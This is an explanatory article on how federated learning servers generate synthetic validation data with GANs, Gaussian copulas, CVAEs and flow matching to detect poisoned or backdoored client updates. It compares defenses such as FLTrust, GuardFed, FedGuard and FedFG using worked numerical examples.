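# Synthetic validation data for detecting poisoned updates in federated learning

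## Why the server needs test data and how it uses it

Federated learning trains a machine learning model on data that stay with separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains a copy of a shared model on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. The server combines these changes into one global model. *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks and defenses by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), lists next-word prediction on Google's keyboard and credit rating at the Chinese bank WeBank among the applications.

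In federated learning, the server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check what a client trained on, and a malicious client can send updates that damage the shared model. Many defenses test each update on validation data, which are labelled examples that the server trusts. A server with too few of these examples, or none, can try to generate them. How good the generated examples must be depends on how the server uses them, which varies considerably between defenses.

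### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current global model, a long vector of parameters $w$, to all clients or to a random selection of them. Client $i$ continues the training on its own dataset $D_i$, arrives at a local model $w_i$ and returns the difference $g_i = w_i - w$, the client update. (Some systems return the whole local model, which amounts to the same thing.) The usual way to combine the updates is federated averaging, or FedAvg, in which each client counts in proportion to its number of training examples:

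$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|D_i|}{N}\,g_i,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta\, g$$

Here $N$ is the total number of examples that the $n$ participating clients hold, and $\eta$ is a learning rate that the server sets. The next round starts from the new $w$.

This average does not limit the influence of any one client. Suppose ten clients hold the same number of examples, and nine send the value 1 for some parameter. If the tenth sends −91, the average is −8.2. The tenth client can produce any average it wants by choosing which number to send.

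### What the attackers want

Untargeted poisoning aims to lower the global model's overall accuracy. In label flipping, a malicious client changes the labels on its data and then trains as usual. In a system that learns to read handwritten digits, for example, it can relabel every digit $l$ as $9-l$, so that its 2s become 7s. A client can also tamper with the update directly, by sending random noise or by reversing the update's sign so that the global model moves away from the solution. In inner product manipulation, it sends a negative multiple of the average of the honest clients' updates.

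A backdoor is a narrower attack, meant to make the model misbehave only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign bears a particular sticker. To plant the backdoor, the malicious client adds stickered pictures with the wrong label to its training data, and often multiplies its update by a large factor so that averaging does not dilute it. A backdoored model can still do well on clean pictures, so a test that uses only clean pictures can miss the backdoor.

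The oldest defenses use no data. They compare the client updates with one another and discard outliers. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter, the trimmed mean drops the extremes before averaging, and Krum picks the update closest to its neighbors. These rules need a majority of honest clients, and even then they can fail. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes attacks that optimize the malicious updates against a given rule. "Byzantine" refers to clients that may behave arbitrarily, through malice or malfunction. With 20 malicious clients out of 100 on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, an attack on Krum raised the error rate from 0.14 to 0.72.

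Differences between honest clients' data, known as heterogeneity, make malicious updates harder to detect. A phone's owner may type in two languages, or a hospital may treat mostly children, so honest updates point in different directions. Researchers usually reproduce this by dividing a public dataset among simulated clients. For each class, they draw the clients' shares from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter alpha sets how even the shares are. At alpha = 100 every client gets nearly the same mixture, while at alpha = 0.1 a few clients hold most of any given class. When honest updates vary widely, a malicious one can go unnoticed among them, so the server needs a reference that does not come from the clients.

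### Scoring by accuracy or loss

The most direct check is for the server to run each client's model on the server's validation data and record the accuracy or the loss, which grows as the model's predictions get worse.

An early version is the scoring rule of Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*. For a proposed gradient $u$ at current parameters $x$ the score is

$$\text{Score}(u)=f_r(x)-f_r(x-\gamma u)-\rho\,\|u\|^2$$

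where $f_r$ is the average loss on a small sample that the server draws, $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ a small constant. The first two terms measure how far the loss would fall if the server took the proposed step, and the last penalizes large steps. The server then averages the highest-scoring gradients and ignores the rest. It draws the sample only after the gradients have arrived, so an attacker cannot tailor a gradient to it. Samples of four images were enough in the experiments, and the convergence proof requires only one honest worker. But Xie and colleagues assume that the server can sample from the same distribution as the workers, and in their analysis of workers with differing data the server holds the entire training set. That is reasonable for a company that farms out its own computation, and it is exactly what federated learning rules out.

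*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* tests each client's effect on the combined model. The server aggregates once with the client and once without it, compares the two error rates (or losses) on 100 validation examples, and removes a preset number of the most harmful clients. Comparing losses worked as well as comparing error rates, or much better. When added to the trimmed mean, the loss test cut the error under a tailored attack from 0.23 to 0.12, the level without any attack. When added to Krum, it only cut the error from 0.72 to 0.58. In a few cases the tests raised the error, which the paper attributes to the removal of honest models.

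Removing a preset number of models requires the server to know roughly how many attackers there are. Later defenses avoid this by setting a cutoff on the scores. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zafar, Teixeira and Toor, 2025) proposes GAN-Filter, which has three options. A fixed threshold accepts every model that scores above a constant. A relative threshold accepts models that beat the current round's mean score. Clustering splits the scores into two groups and keeps the group that contains the best client. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL. One variant uses the median loss as a relative threshold, and another keeps the largest cluster of losses.

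An invented example shows how much the choice matters. In one round, five honest clients score 0.92, 0.90, 0.89, 0.86 and 0.84 on the validation data. In another round, the fifth client is malicious and scores 0.30.

| Rule | Accepted when all five are honest | Accepted when the fifth is malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold at 0.80 | 5 | 4 |
| Fixed threshold at 0.91 | 1 | 1 |
| Above the mean | 3 | 4 |
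| At or above the median | 3 | 3 |
| Two clusters, keep the best | 3 | 4 |

Every rule catches the attacker. A fixed threshold also accepts honest clients if it is well chosen, but choosing it before training starts is hard. The mean and the two-cluster split adapt to the round, but they always reject somebody, even when there is no attacker. The median rule always discards about half the clients. Dou and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the largest-cluster variant as the remedy, since it can accept all the honest clients as one group when their losses are close together.

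### Counting the errors

Two rates separate the mistakes in the table. The true positive rate is the share of malicious updates that a defense rejects, and the true negative rate is the share of honest updates that it accepts:

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{\text{malicious rejected}}{\text{all malicious}},\qquad \text{TNR}=\frac{\text{honest accepted}}{\text{all honest}}$$

If a round has three malicious and seven honest clients, and the server rejects two malicious clients and one honest client, the true positive rate is 0.67 and the true negative rate is 0.86. The false rejection rate is one minus the true negative rate, and some papers, including Dou and colleagues', call it the false positive rate.

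A defense can do well on one rate and badly on the other. Zafar and colleagues tested the fixed threshold on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with nearly identical data at every client. It rejected every malicious update but accepted only 3% of the honest ones. The global model ended at about 56% accuracy, compared with 88% for plain averaging without attackers. The mean rule did far better there, but, as in the invented example, its true negative rate fell from 0.96 when 30% of the clients were malicious to 0.60 when none were. Attackers lower the mean, so honest clients easily exceed it. Without attackers, honest clients are compared only with one another, and some fall below the mean.

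Dou and colleagues report that 94% of the classifications by SafeFL's median variant on CIFAR-10 were correct when no client was malicious. As described, that variant flags half the clients in each round, so only about 50% should have been correct. Either the experiments used a different rule or the figure is wrong.

### Scoring by direction

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server uses trusted data to compute a reference update rather than to test the clients' models. It holds a small clean training set, called the root dataset, and in every round it trains the global model on this set as a client would, which produces the reference update $g_0$. The server then trusts each client update according to how closely its direction matches that of $g_0$.

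The calculation has three steps. The server first computes the cosine of the angle between the client update and the reference, and replaces negative values with zero:

$$TS_i=\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i,g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right)$$

It then rescales every client update to the length of the reference:

$$\bar g_i=\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

Finally it averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights:

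$$g=\frac{\sum_i TS_i\,\bar g_i}{\sum_i TS_i}$$

Suppose a model has only two parameters and the reference update is $g_0=(2,0)$, which has length 2. Clients A and B are honest. Client C is malicious. It has reversed the sign of an update like B's and multiplied it by 50.

| Client | Update | Cosine | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 3) | 0.8 | 0.8 | (1.6, 1.2) |
| B | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.6 | (1.2, −1.6) |
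| C | (−30, 40) | −0.6 | 0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |

The weighted sum is 0.8 × (1.6, 1.2) + 0.6 × (1.2, −1.6) = (2, 0), and dividing it by the total trust of 1.4 gives a global update of about (1.43, 0). A plain average of the three original updates would have been about (−8.5, 14.1), almost entirely due to C's update.

C could do better by sending (30, 40). Its cosine would be 0.6, it would enter the average with that weight, and the global update would become (1.36, 0.48). The attacker would shift the global update's direction somewhat, but rescaling would cut C's update from length 50 to length 2. Rescaling also lengthens short updates such as B's. Cao and colleagues do this on purpose, reasoning that small updates more often come from honest clients.

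The server leaves the reference update out of the average because a root dataset this small may not match the clients' data and would bias the model toward its own peculiarities. In the experiments, root datasets of fewer than 100 examples were enough. On handwritten digits, with 60% of the clients malicious and using an attack designed against FLTrust, the error rate was 0.04, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. Cao and colleagues add that the method works as long as the root data do not differ too much from the clients' overall data.

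Accuracy scoring only requires examples on which honest models score better than poisoned ones, and Dou and colleagues argue that these examples need not resemble the clients' data at all. Direction scoring, as used in FLTrust, requires examples that produce a training step pointing roughly the same way as the honest clients' steps. An odd-looking synthetic image might therefore work for accuracy scoring but not for direction scoring.

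### Why trusted data are hard to get

New defenses still rely on a real root dataset. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a reference direction from a vetted root dataset and pulls the client updates toward it, and *Federated Art Chase* (2026) applies FLTrust with a retained root set to federated fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues consider the cost of collecting such a dataset modest. Google has had its employees type on its keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction, and a company can pay people to label a hundred digits.

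A server's operator can surely afford to label a hundred digits, but labels for other kinds of data can cost much more. *GuardFed* (2025) describes collecting a sufficiently large validation set by a single server as often infeasible in practice. Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, in *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025), raise two objections that money does not resolve. The first is that a server can hardly know how the clients' data are distributed, so it cannot tell whether its hundred examples represent them. The second is that keeping validation data on the server may itself intrude on the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. The privacy objection is strong if the examples come from clients, but much weaker if the operator's employees created them. The unknown distribution is the harder problem, because the server would have to look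 at the clients' data to settle it.

A generator offers a way around the collecting. Most of the defenses at issue use some form of conditional generator, a model that produces an example for a requested class label. The server can ask for the same number of examples of every class, as many as it wants, and in some designs make fresh ones each round, without asking any client for a single record. The labels come free, because the server chose them. Whether the examples deserve those labels, and whether they resemble anything the clients hold, depends on what the generator learned from. (FoundationFL, the defense that Fang and colleagues propose, generates synthetic updates by copying one client's update several times, and produces no synthetic data.)

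Servers get test data from four sources. One is seed data, a few real examples on the server from which a generator makes more. For tables of records, GuardFed fits a statistical model called a Gaussian copula to a small number of existing rows and draws new rows from it. The server still has to obtain the seeds, and the new rows can only vary what the seeds contain.

A server with no data can use the global model to generate synthetic validation data. GAN-Filter trains its generator until the current global model assigns the requested label to the generated image. SafeFL stores the global models from the first 25 or 30 rounds and constructs 100 synthetic examples on which training would reproduce the same sequence of models. These methods need no outside data, but they rely on the same model that the attack targets.

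Clients can train generators on their own data and send those to the server instead of examples. In *FedFG* (2026), the server merges these generators, including any from malicious clients, and produces synthetic features for each class. These features are the internal representations that a classifier works on, not whole images. The server then checks how well each client's classifier labels them.

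A server can generate test data with large models pretrained on data from the web. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) builds its test set with the image generator Stable Diffusion and the language model ChatGPT-3.5. This set is independent of every client, honest or malicious, so nothing ensures that it resembles the honest clients' data.

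## Expanding a small clean dataset held by the server

If a server has some clean examples, but too few for a reliable test, it can fit a generator to them and sample any number of additional examples. Several defenses for images use a generative adversarial network (GAN) as the generator. For tabular data, a much simpler statistical model can be enough.

### How a GAN trains

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it is real. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, give the standard objective:

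$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The discriminator adjusts its weights to raise this value by giving high probabilities to real images and low ones to generated images. The generator adjusts its weights to lower the value, which it can do only by producing images that the discriminator rates as real. Training alternates between the two networks, one small step at a time.

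Suppose the discriminator gives real images a probability of 0.9 and generated ones 0.2. The value is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. The value falls as the generator improves. If the generated images become indistinguishable from real ones, the discriminator's best option is to output 0.5 every time, and the value settles at 2 log 0.5, or about −1.39.

The generator learns about real images only through the discriminator, and the server supplies the only real images the discriminator receives.

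A plain GAN produces images without labels, so the server cannot measure a client's accuracy on them. A conditional GAN gives both networks the class label as an extra input. If the label is 7, for example, the discriminator judges whether the image is a realistic 7, and the generator learns to produce one.

### PDGAN

PDGAN, a 2019 defense, was an early attempt to test clients on GAN output. *A Systematic Review of Federated Generative Models* (Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro, 2024) describes it as reconstructing training data from the model updates and filtering out attackers with a preset accuracy threshold. In each round, the server runs every client's model on the generated images and excludes from the average any client whose accuracy is below the threshold.

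*Detecting and mitigating poisoning attacks in federated learning using generative adversarial networks* (Zhao, 2022) is the journal version, intended for networks of sensors and other small devices. The GAN generates the auditing data during federated training. Zhao tested the defense on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and reports that it detected and mitigated the poisoning on both. These pictures are very easy to imitate, so the result is weak evidence that the defense would work on photographs or medical scans. The preset threshold is also a problem because the right value depends on the quality of the generated images and on how far the clients' models have progressed, both of which change during training.

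Later papers differ on what PDGAN learns from. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro describe a reconstruction from updates, while Zafar and colleagues, whose GAN-Filter learns from the global model alone, count PDGAN among the defenses that need an external validation dataset. PDGAN's basic idea is reconstruction from updates, but it may also use auxiliary data. The discriminator of a standard GAN needs real images to compare with the generated ones, and updates contain only parameter changes. A server could take the parameters from the clients and the images from an auxiliary dataset. If PDGAN works this way, it needs seed data, and malicious updates can still influence the images it generates.

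Reconstruction also conflicts with the purpose of federated learning. Vedadi Gargary and De Cristofaro list GANs that rebuild clients' private data among the attacks on such systems, and here the server would be rebuilding that data as a defense.

### De-Pois and the value of generated images

The best evidence on how much a GAN can expand a small set of real images comes from outside federated learning. Chen and colleagues built De-Pois for centralized training, where one party holds all the data and suspects that some of it is poisoned. De-Pois therefore checks individual examples rather than client updates. Its operator trusts only a small part of the data, and a conditional GAN expands that part to the size of the full dataset.

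Chen and colleagues expected the output of a plain conditional GAN to lack variety, especially with few real examples, so they added a third network, the authenticator. It predicts the label of each generated example and feeds its errors back into the GAN's training. The detector is the discriminator of a second GAN, trained on the expanded dataset. It flags any example whose score is more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average for that dataset. Adding the authenticator improved the detector's accuracy by at least 0.03.

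To test whether synthetic examples could replace real ones, Chen and colleagues trained one model on the expanded dataset and another on the same number of real, clean examples. The two models were about equally good at telling poisoned examples from clean ones, on CIFAR-10 and on two small tabular datasets.

But the trusted share in these experiments was 20%, which for CIFAR-10 means 10,000 labeled photographs. A server with that many clean photographs hardly needs a generator, since FLTrust needed fewer than 100 examples. De-Pois did worse with smaller shares. Against an attack on CIFAR-10 that uses subtly altered but correctly labeled images, its accuracy was 0.93 with 30% trusted data and 0.76 with 5%. Cutting the share from 5% to 0.5% lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average across three datasets. For CIFAR-10, 0.5% is 250 photographs, more than many servers could easily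 collect for a specialized task. Poison among the trusted examples lowered accuracy by about 10 points, and performance dropped quickly once more than a fifth of them were poisoned.

The GAN was also slow, taking about nine minutes to produce 500 CIFAR-10 images on a consumer graphics card. This is a serious delay if the server needs fresh images every round.

### The Gaussian copula

Most federated learning tasks that raise questions of fairness use tabular data, such as loan applications. *GuardFed* replaces the GAN with a Gaussian copula for this data. The copula models the distribution of each column separately from how the columns vary together, and fitting it requires no neural network.

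Take an invented table of four people, with their ages and weekly working hours:

| Person | Age | Hours | Position of age | Position of hours | Normal score of age | Normal score of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 20 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| B | 35 | 45 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 45 | 40 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The server first replaces each value $x$ with its position in the column, $u=F(x)$, a number between 0 and 1. Here the position is the value's rank divided by five, which avoids positions of exactly 0 or 1. The server then converts each position into a normal score, $z=\Phi^{-1}(u)$, the point with a share $u$ of the area under the standard bell curve to its left. Age and hours are now on the same scale.

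Next the server measures how the scores vary together. *GuardFed* uses their covariance matrix, but with only four rows, rescaling it to a correlation matrix is safer. The correlation here is 0.83, which means older people in the table tend to work longer hours.

To create a new person, the server draws a pair of scores from a two-dimensional normal distribution with that correlation. Suppose it draws 0.50 for age and 0.20 for hours. It uses the bell curve to turn these back into positions, $\Phi(0.50)=0.69$ and $\Phi(0.20)=0.58$. In the age column, 0.69 falls a little less than halfway between C, who is 45, and D, who is 60, so the synthetic person is 52. In the hours column, 0.58 falls just below the 45 hours at position 0.6, so the person works 44 hours a week.

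This synthetic person matches nobody in the table, but every part of the record is derived from the four people in it. No matter how many rows the server draws this way, none will have an age below 25 or above 60. The copula also reduces the relation between two columns to a single number, their correlation. If working hours rose until middle age and then fell, the correlation could be close to zero, and the copula would assign long working weeks about equally often to young, middle-aged and old people.

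### GuardFed's trust score

GuardFed aims to protect the model's fairness as well as its accuracy. A malicious client can swap the recorded sex or race of the people in its data before training, which pushes the global model toward treating these groups differently. The server therefore uses its synthetic rows to check the direction of each client's update, as in FLTrust, and how the client's model treats the groups.

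For the first check, the server trains a reference model on the synthetic rows. It gives each row a weight that removes any link between the sensitive attribute $a$ and the label $y$:

$$w=\frac{\Pr(a)\,\Pr(y)}{\Pr(a,y)}$$

Suppose 100 rows describe 50 men, 30 of whom have high incomes, and 50 women, 10 of whom do. A woman with a high income gets the weight 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 2, and a man with a high income gets 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.67. After weighting, each group counts as having 20 high earners out of 50, so sex alone no longer helps the reference model predict income.

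The deviation index, $\text{Dev}_n$, is FLTrust's trust score with a different reference, the step from the current global model to this reference model. Despite the name, a high deviation index means that the client's update agrees with the reference. It is unclear whether the server renews the reference model every round, as in FLTrust, because *GuardFed*'s formulas number the model by round but its algorithm trains it once, before the first round. If the server trains it only once, it always compares client updates with a step toward the same fixed model. This would become a problem when the global model had learned more from the clients than it could from the server's few rows, because honest updates might then point away from the reference model.

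The fairness index is the gap between two groups in how often the client's model gives a positive prediction to people whose true label is positive:

$$\text{Fair}_n=\left|\Pr(M_n(x)=1\mid a=0,\,y=1)-\Pr(M_n(x)=1\mid a=1,\,y=1)\right|$$

Trust falls exponentially as this gap grows, at a rate set by the constant $\tau$:

$$\text{Trust}_n=\text{Dev}_n\cdot e^{-\tau\,\text{Fair}_n}$$

Suppose two clients each have a deviation index of 0.6 and $\tau=5$. One client's model recognizes 80% of the high-earning men and 78% of the high-earning women, so its gap is 0.02 and its trust is 0.54. The other client's model recognizes 80% of these men and 60% of these women, so its gap is 0.20 and its trust is 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the server accepts the first client and rejects the second.

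The server then takes a plain average of the accepted updates. Unlike FLTrust, it does not rescale them to a common length, so an attacker who gets past the threshold can still gain influence by sending a very long update.

### Results on COMPAS and Adult

*GuardFed* tests the defense on two public datasets. COMPAS is used to predict reoffending, with race as the sensitive attribute, and Adult is used to predict income, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Twenty of the 100 clients took part in each round, and 20% of all clients were malicious. The server held 1% of the original training data and used it to generate synthetic data equal to another 4%.

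The attackers combined the swapped attributes with inner product manipulation. In the split attack, which *GuardFed* treats as the hardest case, some malicious clients attacked fairness while the others attacked accuracy. The table gives the results for the split attack with heterogeneous clients. The gap is the same measure as the fairness index, but calculated for the global model, and lower is better.

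| Defense | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS gap | Adult accuracy | Adult gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 54.6% | 0.034 | 78.3% | 0.025 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 65.3% | 0.258 | 82.1% | 0.018 |
| FLTrust | 63.2% | 0.217 | 81.7% | 0.220 |
| GuardFed | 65.8% | 0.055 | 82.6% | 0.015 |

The small fairness gaps for plain averaging are misleading, because a model that is inaccurate for everyone also has small gaps. GuardFed was the most accurate of the defenses that worked, but the median, which uses no server data, came within about half a percentage point of it on both datasets.

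GuardFed's advantage is mainly in fairness. On COMPAS, its fairness gap was about a fifth of the median's and a quarter of FLTrust's. On Adult, it barely beat the median under this attack, but it did much better when the attackers only swapped the attribute (0.011 against 0.133). Its accuracy changed by less than 1.5 points as the malicious share of clients rose from zero to half.

*GuardFed* calls the heterogeneous setting highly uneven, but its Dirichlet parameter was 5, which is mild compared with 0.1, where a few clients hold most of a class. The results therefore show little about how the reference update would treat honest clients with very unusual data. However, when $\tau$ was 50, the model broke down completely under the split attack. At that setting, a gap of only 0.05 cuts a client's trust by more than nine-tenths, so the server was probably rejecting honest clients along with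 malicious ones.

FairGuard, an earlier defense, groups the clients' models by their behavior on randomly generated data, so it needs no seeds. When attackers only swapped the sensitive attribute on COMPAS, FairGuard kept its accuracy at 65% but left a fairness gap of 0.116, compared with 0.004 for GuardFed. Under the split attack, FairGuard's accuracy fell to 54%. GuardFed's more realistic test rows may explain some of the difference, but FairGuard was designed only for attacks on fairness, and it scores clients by a different rule.

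### What the synthetic rows contributed

Measuring the generator's own contribution would require changing only the server's data and holding the rest of GuardFed fixed. The closest test in *GuardFed* used Adult with heterogeneous clients and increased the server's dataset from 1% of the total, all real, to 10%. Accuracy and fairness both improved as the dataset grew. Under the split attack, the fairness gap fell from about 0.07 at 4% to about 0.01 at 10%.

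These figures are hard to reconcile with the main results, where the gap under the same attack was already 0.015 with 5%. Either nearly all of the improvement came between 4% and 5%, or the gap varies so much from run to run that small differences mean little.

Even if the trend is real, *GuardFed* reports no run in which the server held 5% real data instead of 1% real and 4% synthetic, so we cannot tell how much worse the synthetic rows are than the real ones they replace. It also reports no run in which the server repeated its real rows five times. That control matters because a larger dataset can mean more training steps for the reference model, and more steps might help even if the added rows contained nothing new. The comparison with FLTrust does not isolate the effect of the synthetic data either, because GuardFed also adds a fairness index. De-Pois did pass a test against an equal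 amount of real data, but its trusted share was twenty times as large as GuardFed's and it used a different kind of generator.

*GuardFed* says that high-quality synthetic data were not its focus, and that a GAN or a language model could replace the copula for other kinds of data. Its results support the defense as a whole, but they are not evidence that the copula is a good substitute for collecting more rows.

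### What the seeds leave out

A generator fitted to seed data has two sources of information, the seeds and its built-in assumptions. The assumptions can help fill gaps in the seeds. If the seeds include people aged 45 and 60, it is reasonable to assume that people aged 52 exist, and including them makes the test set less sensitive to the quirks of a few records. But if the seeds include no students, no assumption in a copula or a GAN could reveal that a third of the clients' customers are students.

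A small clean sample can miss a small group by chance. COMPAS has roughly 7,000 records, so a 1% sample is about 70 people. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 70 misses it entirely about 24% of the time. A 5% sample of 350 real people would miss it less than once in a thousand times. Using a generator to expand the 70 to 350 leaves the risk at 24%, because the generator can't add a group that is missing from its seeds. If the sample includes one member of the group, the server gets several synthetic members whose group characteristics all come from that one person.

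The same arithmetic applies to the fairness index. The 70 seeds might include 15 people with a positive label in each racial group. A gap between two rates, each estimated from 15 people, has a standard error of nearly 0.2, which is larger than most gaps GuardFed is supposed to detect. Measuring the gap on 350 synthetic rows makes the estimate look more precise, but the added precision depends on how accurate the copula's assumptions are.

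Chen and colleagues tested the effect of missing groups by giving De-Pois trusted photographs from five to ten of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Its accuracy fell as the number of classes decreased. In federated learning, such an omission is likely to harm honest clients. A children's hospital could train a good model for its patients that still does badly on a test set generated from adults' records.

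GuardFed's experiments largely avoid this problem because the server's 1% came from the same dataset as the clients' records. A real server would get its seed records from employees, volunteers or one cooperative client, and these may differ from the other clients' records in ways the server cannot check.

Seeds can also go out of date. The 2021 survey *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* points out that the data distribution drifts over the rounds, so a GAN used for auditing needs continuous training. If the generator learns from seeds, the server would also have to collect new ones.

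## Using generators trained by the clients

The clients' data contain the groups that a server's seeds may lack, so some defenses have the clients train the generators. Each client fits a small generator to its private data and sends it to the server with its update. The server can then draw test examples without receiving anyone's records, but some of the generators will come from malicious clients.

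### FedGuard and its autoencoders

*FEDGUARD* (Chelli, Prigent and colleagues, 2023) uses a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) as the generator. It is unrelated to GuardFed, the defense for tabular data, and to the later *FedGuard* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), which has clients train on an extra batch of data that the server specifies.

An autoencoder consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code $z$, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. The decoder of a plain autoencoder makes a poor generator because the server cannot determine which codes decode to realistic images.

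A variational autoencoder solves this by controlling where the codes lie. For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation, and training draws the number from that normal distribution. A penalty keeps these distributions close to the standard normal. The conditional version also gives both networks the class label $y$. Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues (2024), in *FedCAM*, give the quantity that training maximizes:

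$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x\mid z,y)]-D_{KL}\big(q(z\mid x,y)\,\|\,p(z\mid y)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is the penalty, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution $q$ is from the standard normal $p$. For a single code number with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is $\tfrac12(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2)$. It is 0 for a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 6.3 for a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

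After training, the server can generate data with the decoder alone, by giving it a code drawn from the standard normal distribution and a chosen label. In *GeFL* (2024), which uses generators to train clients with different kinds of model, a CVAE decoder takes a label and 16 random numbers for a digit, or a label and 50 random numbers for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

In a round of FedGuard, as Bellafqira and colleagues describe it, the server sends the global model and a CVAE to the clients, which train both on their own data. They return the trained model and the CVAE's decoder. The server generates labeled images with the decoders, runs every client's model on them, and leaves the models that perform badly out of the average.

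Chelli and colleagues tested FedGuard with 100 clients, against label flipping, sign flipping, added noise and an attack that sets all parameters to the same value. They report that it beat earlier defenses and still worked when half the clients were malicious, while the others failed. It also worked from the first round, without outside data or pretraining.

Whether the result at 50% extends to other attacks depends on what the malicious decoders produce. Sign flipping, noise and same-value attacks can damage a client's model and leave its decoder intact, in which case all the test images are good. An attacker could also train its decoder on wrong labels. Suppose ten clients each supply 100 test images, and three malicious decoders label every image wrongly. An honest model that is 95% accurate on the good images matches almost none of the wrong labels, so it scores about 0.67 overall. A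 malicious model that matches 95% of the wrong labels scores about 0.29. With five malicious clients, both kinds of model score about 0.48, and the server can't tell them apart. A defense like FedGuard can therefore withstand 50% malicious clients only if their decoders are less harmful than this.

Bellafqira and colleagues object that FedGuard requires a lot of communication and computing from the clients. Their defense, FedCAM, uses a CVAE to detect models with unusual internal activations rather than to generate test images. This reduces the burden on the clients, but the server must hold a set of representative labeled images, a requirement FedGuard was meant to avoid.

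### Flow matching in FedFG

In *FedFG*, the generators produce features instead of whole images. Each client's model consists of an extractor, which turns an image into a feature vector, and a classifier, which turns that vector into class probabilities. The client shares the classifier with the server, but the extractor never leaves the client. The experiments used LeNet-5, a small image network, with its first two layers, which are convolutional, as the extractor and its last three as the classifier.

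In each round, a client downloads the global classifier and the global generator. It trains its extractor and classifier together on its own data. It then freezes the extractor and trains the generator to imitate the extractor's output for each class. Finally, it uploads the classifier and the generator.

The generator uses flow matching, a method that learns to move random noise gradually until it resembles real data. The client takes a real feature vector $h_1$ with label $y$, draws a noise vector $h_0$, and picks a random time $t$ between 0 and 1. It then computes a point on the straight line between the two vectors, to which it can add a little extra noise:

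$$h_t=(1-t)\,h_0+t\,h_1$$

Something that travels along this line in one unit of time has the constant velocity $h_1-h_0$. The network $v$ receives the point, the time and the label, and has to predict the velocity:

$$\mathcal{L}_{FM}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(h_t,t,y)-(h_1-h_0)\big\|^2$$

For example, if the feature vector is (4, 2), the noise vector is (0, −1) and the time is 0.5, then the point is (2, 0.5) and the correct velocity is (4, 3). If the network predicts (3, 3), the squared error is 1. Lines from many pairs pass near the same point, so the network learns an average of their velocities.

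To generate a feature vector, the server draws new noise, chooses a label, and moves the noise in small steps along the predicted velocities from time 0 to time 1.

The same feature can mean different things at different clients, since the extractors aren't averaged. The 17th feature might respond to curves at one client and to corners at another. Starting every round from the same global classifier encourages compatible features but doesn't guarantee them.

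### How FedFG's server scores the clients

The server averages all the uploaded generators into a preliminary global generator. It uses this generator to produce synthetic features with evenly distributed labels, then runs every client's classifier on those features.

The accuracy score $s_i$ is the share of synthetic features that client $i$'s classifier labels correctly. The server divides it by the sum of all clients' scores to get a relative score $\alpha_i$ (not the Dirichlet alpha), and rejects the client if $\alpha_i$ is below $1/(2N)$, where $N$ is the number of clients. The server therefore rejects any client that scores less than half the average.

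The outlier score measures how much a client's predictions differ from everyone else's. For two clients with probability vectors $p_i$ and $p_j$ on the same feature, the Hellinger distance is

$$d_H(p_i,p_j)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\|\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{p_j}\big\|_2$$

The distance ranges from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. With two classes, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) are 0.10 apart, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are 0.63 apart. A client's outlier score $o_i$ is its average distance to all the other clients over the synthetic features.

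The cutoff for the outlier score depends on the median $m$ of all the scores and on their median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from $m$:

$$\tau=m+3\times1.4826\times\text{MAD}$$

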